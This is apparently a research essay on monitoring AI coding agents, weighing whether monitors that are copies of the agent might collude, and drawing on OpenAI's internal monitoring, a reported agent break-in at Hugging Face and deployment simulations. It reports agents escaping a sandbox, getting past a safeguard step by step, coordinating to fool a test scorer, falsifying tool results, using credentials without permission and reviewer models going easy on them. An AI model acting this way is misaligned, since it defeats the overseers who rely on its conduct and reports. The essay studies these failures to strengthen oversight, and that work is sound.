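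A developer could show the suspect monitor only the actions and have a trusted monitor read the reasoning. A weak trusted model may spot a remark like the one at step 134 even if it can't follow the code, and it would be much less likely than the suspect monitor to suppress a warning on purpose. The two monitors might also make fewer of the same mistakes, since they would read different text. But neither would see how the remark related to the login at step 152. Reviewers who opened every run that either monitor flagged would also have to deal with both monitors' false flags.

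Splitting the views between two copies of the agent would be less useful, because the copy that saw the actions and the copy that read the reasoning could each still recognise the breach and ignore it.

Researchers have compared the three basic views many times with monitors that were presumably doing their best. *Gaming the Judge* also compared original and altered reasoning for identical actions. None of these experiments measured whether a monitor with a motive to protect the agent stays silent more often when it reads the reasoning, and the calculation depends on that difference. OpenAI's tests of Astra didn't include a colluding monitor either.

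Developers could begin to fill this gap by showing the same monitor each staged violation twice, once with the reasoning and once without. The reasoning should usually make an honest monitor more suspicious of a bad run. If it repeatedly made the monitor less suspicious, a person could check whether it had supplied a relevant fact, such as the user's permission, or just an excuse. The developer could then have an unrelated model rewrite the reasoning and repeat the test. If the monitor was still lenient, that would suggest the argument itself was responsible. Otherwise, the likely cause would be the original's style or a signal to the monitor. Separately, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* recommends flagging any run in which the reasoning and the final answer diverge.

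A monitor from another company might have less reason to protect the agent, but it may not be able to see the agent's full reasoning. Developers often give outsiders only summaries, and when UK AISI tested Astra, it found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

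## What has been observed in deployed agents and their monitors

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew which runs were bad because they had arranged them. A developer monitoring real work doesn't know in advance which runs are bad, and learns about misbehaviour largely from the monitor's flags. As far as GovAI is aware, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published anything about reviewing their internal agents' work in this way.

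### OpenAI's internal monitor

By March 2026, OpenAI was monitoring about 99.9% of the work its employees gave to coding agents. Some of these agents can read the code and documentation of their safeguards, so they have unusually good opportunities to get past them. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time. It read each finished session in full, including the chain of thought, and gave anything suspicious a category and a severity level.

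*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in five months, each within 30 minutes of the session's end. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations, at most one in 10,000, reached a moderate level, and many of those came from employees deliberately testing the system.

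The real cases mostly involved agents that tried too hard to finish a task. One agent got an "access denied" error and tried several ways around it before settling on a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged the behaviour. Rewriting the instructions made such incidents less frequent but did not stop them.

OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with reports from employees, and found that the monitor had flagged everything they reported and more. This is limited evidence that the monitor misses little. Even if employees had reported 20 cases and the monitor had flagged all of them, its miss rate for cases of that kind could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The comparison also leaves out cases that no employee noticed, which are probably harder to catch. The monitor got a perfect score on a test with planted sabotage, but OpenAI acknowledges that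 the test is easier than real work in several respects. OpenAI also says it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in ordinary traffic.

### A model that watches itself

When OpenAI described this system, a reader objected that the company was using its latest AI to monitor itself. The reader suggested that if the model started scheming, it might decide not to report itself.

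Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, agreed that this was a concern and that the company needed to watch for collusion and measure it. He still thought the most powerful models made the best monitors on balance, partly because the main problem OpenAI saw was agents obsessed with completing the task, or with appearing to complete it. He added that several monitors, including older models, read every trajectory.

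The older models are a safeguard if only the newest has acquired an aim it would protect. They help less if the aim, or the leniency, comes from training that all of the company's models share. Another reader pointed out that small models trained to imitate a developer's latest large model might inherit that model's faults, so a small monitor isn't necessarily independent.

OpenAI could learn a lot from cases where its monitors disagree, such as when an older monitor flags a trajectory, the newest one passes it, and people who read it agree with the older monitor. A few such cases would be unsurprising, because any monitor makes mistakes. But OpenAI would have reason to investigate if they were more common when the newest monitor read the newest model's work than when it read other models' work. Williams's reply didn't include figures on disagreements.

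A third reader asked whether OpenAI had tested the monitor against attacks designed to escape it. OpenAI answered that a model would first have to think of such an attack, and that the monitor would probably detect this because models had so little control over their chains of thought. That answer was reasonable in March but became weaker in September, when Astra proved far better than its predecessors at controlling short chains of thought.

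### Acceptable steps with an unacceptable result

In July 2026, OpenAI described a long-running model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry and was useful because it was persistent. It often kept looking for a way past restrictions that would usually have stopped earlier models. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but the public benchmark it was working on included instructions to post them to a public code repository. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted the results to the repository.

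In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and tried to get them. A safeguard blocked its first attempt. The model then got past it through a series of steps that each looked acceptable, although OpenAI would not have approved the result.

The model stated in its messages to the user, and in its reasoning, that it was working around the safeguard. The control failed because it examined one action at a time. A monitor that read the whole trajectory would have had these statements as evidence. The case therefore supports whole-trajectory monitoring, but it doesn't show how well such a monitor would work on an agent that didn't state its intentions.

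After adding the trajectory monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low in severity. One miss was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, which failed only because it timed out. That rating may be too low, since the command could have interrupted someone's work.

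OpenAI doesn't report how many cases it replayed, and the model didn't necessarily misbehave in the same way each time. OpenAI had also trained the model to retain its instructions better over long runs, so a better agent, a better monitor or both could explain why there were no serious incidents in the weeks after it restored access.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. A week earlier, several hundred of its agents were breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

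METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a place to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

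There is no evidence that a monitor took part in the attack or covered for it. The agents believed that a model would read their transcripts and disqualify cheaters, but OpenAI had not set one up to do so. METR's investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's other safeguards worked. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every evaluation and training run in which Astra uses tools, which suggests that some of these runs were not monitored before. The 99.9% coverage in March was for internal coding work, which might not include a test like ExploitGym.

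OpenAI had warnings that didn't depend on an AI monitor. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a team noticed models reaching the open internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company didn't learn of the July break-in until a week after it happened. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

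Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that monitoring chains of thought offers little practical protection, because detecting misbehaviour in one trajectory is different from raising a useful alarm across millions. The distinction is a good one, but the conclusion goes too far, because the alarm did go off in June and people judged it unimportant.

### What the agents' cooperation shows

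The incident is the best record so far of copies of a model cooperating without being asked to, and it is relevant to several of the theoretical arguments about collusion. It provides little evidence about colluding monitors.

METR observed that the agents often understood terse messages that seemed to lack necessary context. It suggests that they had a shared background because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This is what we would expect from the argument about focal points, but the agents still relied on many explicit messages. A monitor and an agent that never communicate would have to coordinate without them.

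Many agents put the group's aim ahead of their own task. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt to get information for the others. Nobody could repay them afterwards, so a shared aim explains their behavior better than bribery does. But the sacrifice was often small, because recruiters looked for agents that had little time left or believed they could no longer get a passing score, and pressed them to volunteer.

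Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. One agent quoted in the posted version of METR's findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, refused because it considered the activity malicious. Its refusal did not stop the attack, and Drexler's argument depends on someone reporting the scheme rather than only refusing to take part.

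Some of this may have an ordinary explanation. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and they may have taken requests on the message board for legitimate instructions. METR did not investigate this possibility.

At least 20% of the agents also expressed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool results. The falsifications METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The login at step 152 of the billing task counts as hard information only if the agent can't change the log. However, the agents showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, where they discussed the tampering openly. In this incident, the reasoning might have been more reliable evidence for a monitor than the record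 of actions.

### Reviewers that took the agents' side

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the three investigators had six days. They had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, at a cost of around $400,000 in computing credits. Sol had also taken part in the attack, so it was reviewing misconduct by its own copies and by a closely related model in a real incident. This is probably the closest anyone has come to observing untrusted monitoring under the conditions that worry people.

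The reviewing agents were often too lenient. METR found that Sol would "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described the change in innocuous terms. The reviewing agent's write-up did not make clear that the agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second reviewing agent to look again, the second agent suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning, since other agents on the message board had approved it.

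METR noticed no reviewer lying and had no specific evidence that either of these two reviewers had understated the deception on purpose. But it couldn't rule out deliberate deception, and it doubts that it would have noticed any. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have prompted it to do the same.

Carelessness explains much of this behavior. The reviewing agents also overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart and invented differences between two datasets, and neither error protected anyone. METR thinks that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and that better instructions helped somewhat. Language models are also known to adopt the point of view of whatever they are reading, a weakness that would lead to the same lenient summaries without any loyalty to copies.

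METR's dataset could help separate these explanations because it included 1,074 ExploitGym transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol. If Sol described its own copies more charitably than it described the research model for similar behavior, leniency toward other models' reasoning could not explain the gap. Giving the same transcripts to a model from another company would be an even better test, because OpenAI made both models in the attack.

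### Replaying recorded work with a new model

OpenAI also uses recorded work to estimate how a new model will behave, a method it calls *deployment simulation*. The procedure is a form of resampling:

1. Take a random sample of recorded conversations and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model produce the next turn, which can include many tool calls.
3. Have a grader model with fixed instructions check that turn for each kind of misbehaviour.
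4. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Suppose the developer in the billing task had come back at step 130 to ask the agent to fix the three failing tests. The simulation would keep the first 130 steps, including the password in the old settings file, and let a different model do everything that followed. Any difference between two models would then come from the models and from chance, because both start from the same situation. (Control researchers have also tested resampling as a safeguard for agents that work at a command line, which is a separate use of the idea.)

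Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested deployment simulation on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

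The largest error in the simulation concerned "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the grader later found 35.2 in real use, about 21 times as many. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo its own recorded conversations. A perfectly realistic simulation would have reproduced the original rates, but the rates differed a good deal, so most of the large errors came from the artificial setting rather than from using older conversations. Had the setting been realistic, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

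GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real conversations, so a successful forecast shows only that it responds to both in the same way. A grader that missed nine out of ten violations in both sets would produce equally good forecasts.

### What the simulation found about Astra

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used the method on 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees, with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol completing the last turn. OpenAI couldn't run them on the original systems again, so another model simulated the tool results using a reconstruction of the files.

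The monitor rated each turn's severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, and level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or higher | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Flags at severity 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
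| Share in which the reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra had 53% fewer severe flags than Sol. If the flags are independent, the 95% range is about 30% to 69% fewer, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages in the company's chat system without asking permission. Contrary to the general trend, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

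OpenAI checked the realism of the simulation by showing Sol the original and simulated versions of a trajectory and asking which was real. Sol chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, while a perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time. A judge that couldn't recognize even poor imitations would also choose them about 50% of the time, so the check depends on how well Sol can detect simulated trajectories.

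The rate of test awareness was 0.76% in the original recordings, which came from several models, and more than 12 times as high for Astra in the simulation. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either Astra or Sol voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. But this excludes only tasks in which a model writes down its suspicion, and Astra writes down less than Sol does.

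### If the scoring monitor is lenient

All of these counts depend on a monitor that judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought. The number of flags is roughly the number of violations multiplied by the monitor's catch rate, plus any false flags. The table ignores false flags and shows the number of violations implied by different invented catch rates.

| Catch rate for Sol | Catch rate for Astra | Sol's violations | Astra's violations | Astra's improvement |
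|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 73 | 34 | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 146 | 68 | 53% |
| 80% | 60% | 91 | 57 | 38% |
| 80% | 37% | 91 | 92 | none |

If the monitor misses the same share of violations in both models, it undercounts violations but still compares the models correctly. The comparison is skewed only if the monitor is more lenient with one model. There is reason to expect this for Astra, whose chain of thought tends to contain less incriminating information than Sol's. This would explain the whole gap between the models only if the monitor's catch rate for Astra were less than half its catch rate for Sol.

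OpenAI doesn't identify the monitor model in this test. A monitor that judged copies of itself leniently would have made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller than it was if the monitor was Sol, and larger if it was Astra.

Some of the other evidence on Astra depends less on reading its chain of thought. When OpenAI added forbidden targets to the hardest ExploitGym tasks, Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The testing company Apollo Research ran a simulated research task in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Anyone can check these labels against the data. These results make it less likely that a lenient monitor produced the whole difference between the two models. But Apollo also found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on its effort setting, and says the low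 rates of misbehaviour are therefore not substantial evidence either way.

The flag counts also seem to depend heavily on how OpenAI defines and looks for misbehaviour. In March, at most one trajectory in 10,000 reached moderate severity. In the simulation, about one in 740 of Sol's turns reached level 3, which seems roughly similar in severity. The models, tasks and method all differed, and OpenAI had gone from tracking 6 categories to 11, so we can't tell from the two figures whether behaviour got worse.

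*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the release, describes the overall picture as troubling because a model that misbehaves less often while getting better at hiding is "exactly the scary combination". We can't tell from the number of flags whether Astra fits that description, since fewer violations and better concealment both lower it.

### From a planted violation to a person

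OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors with planted violations, but a flag doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. Suppose a developer plants 100 violations and the monitor flags 90. If a second filter discards 18 of those flags as false alarms, and reviewers dismiss another 18 of the 72 that reach them, someone acts on 54 of the 100 violations. GovAI complains that Anthropic publishes the share of planted violations that its monitor flags (the 90 in this example) but not the share that reaches reviewers (the 72).

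OpenAI's tests of Astra show that what happens after a monitor flags a problem matters. The company instructed Astra to carry out sabotage during real coding tasks in a copy of its infrastructure, then removed that instruction from the record before the monitor read it. Specialised monitors caught nearly all of this sabotage, but the system OpenAI actually uses ranks each problem by urgency and pages the security team only for the top rank. Astra had some success at avoiding that rank, which a developer would have missed if it counted every flag as a success.

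GovAI recommends that companies publish five things:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of planted violations that reach a human reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewer escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection
- evidence that the planted violations resemble real ones

The first and fourth would have been useful in the Hugging Face case, where the relevant runs may have been outside the monitored share and detection took a week. The third concerns people, who also misjudged the alert in June. None of the five directly measures collusion, although a high figure for the second would make it less likely that a monitor always stays silent.

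OpenAI has also begun to monitor Astra's work for customers. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the work continues, while a task run through the API ends. OpenAI expects some false alarms, especially on long tasks. Customers' reactions could provide evidence of these false alarms, but are much less likely to reveal violations that the monitor missed.

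### What a lack of flags leaves open

Every flag that OpenAI's monitors have raised at the highest severity level has been a false alarm or the result of a staged test. This would be expected if the models aren't scheming, but also if they are and the monitor is colluding with them.

A lack of correct flags could mean that the agent isn't scheming or that the monitor isn't reporting it. These possibilities are hard to separate when the monitor is a copy of the agent, because whatever made the agent scheme would probably be present in the monitor too. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model schemes and, if it does, a 50% chance that a copy of it would never flag it. After tens of millions of trajectories without a correct flag, the chance of scheming falls only to about 2.6%. With an unrelated monitor that had only a 5% chance of never flagging a scheming model, it would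 fall to about 0.3%. Both results assume that a scheming model would have tried something detectable by now, but it might still be waiting.

Planted violations can provide better evidence than an absence of reported problems if they are realistic and come in pairs. A developer could create these pairs by resampling, holding a task's history fixed and drawing final turns from the monitor's own model and another company's model until each had committed the same violation. The monitor would then score both. If it flagged 80% of the other model's violations and 50% of those by its own copies, 100 pairs would be enough to show that the gap wasn't due to chance. Rewriting both versions in the same style would show whether the monitor was responding to familiar wording.

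The monitor could still suspect that it was being tested. OpenAI measured this suspicion in the agents it simulated, and could look for it in its monitors' reasoning in the same way. Its results suggest that simulated records might raise this suspicion more often than real ones. A developer could reduce the problem by mixing real violations that people had already confirmed into the monitor's ordinary cases. Astra's unauthorised use of the service token would be suitable if it had happened in live work.

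The most informative cases are real violations discovered without the monitor's help. Network logs, complaints from other companies and employees' reports can all expose them. In early July, the agents' heavy use of a shared system caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. After such a discovery, a developer could look up the score the monitor gave that trajectory at the time and the reasons it wrote. Because the violation was real, the trajectory would have contained no sign of a test. Such incidents are rare, and the ones that surface tend to be conspicuous, so they are better for catching a monitor that always protects its copies than for measuring how often a more selective one does.

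Outsiders could check this work, but so far they have seen only parts of it. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own simulations of Astra, without relying on OpenAI's monitor. It found that Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. METR had unusually deep access to the Hugging Face transcripts, but OpenAI set the dates, could redact the report, and kept its safeguards out of scope. A commenter on the posted version called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted access closer to what investigators get after a plane crash.

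The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full investigation should cover, including which safeguards were active and whether copies of a model colluded. To investigate a monitor, investigators would also need its past scores and written reasoning, the trajectories it had passed, and a way to read all of this without relying on the same model. METR had to use Sol to review Sol, so an audit for collusion would require a developer to let at least one other company's model read its own model's unedited chains of thought.
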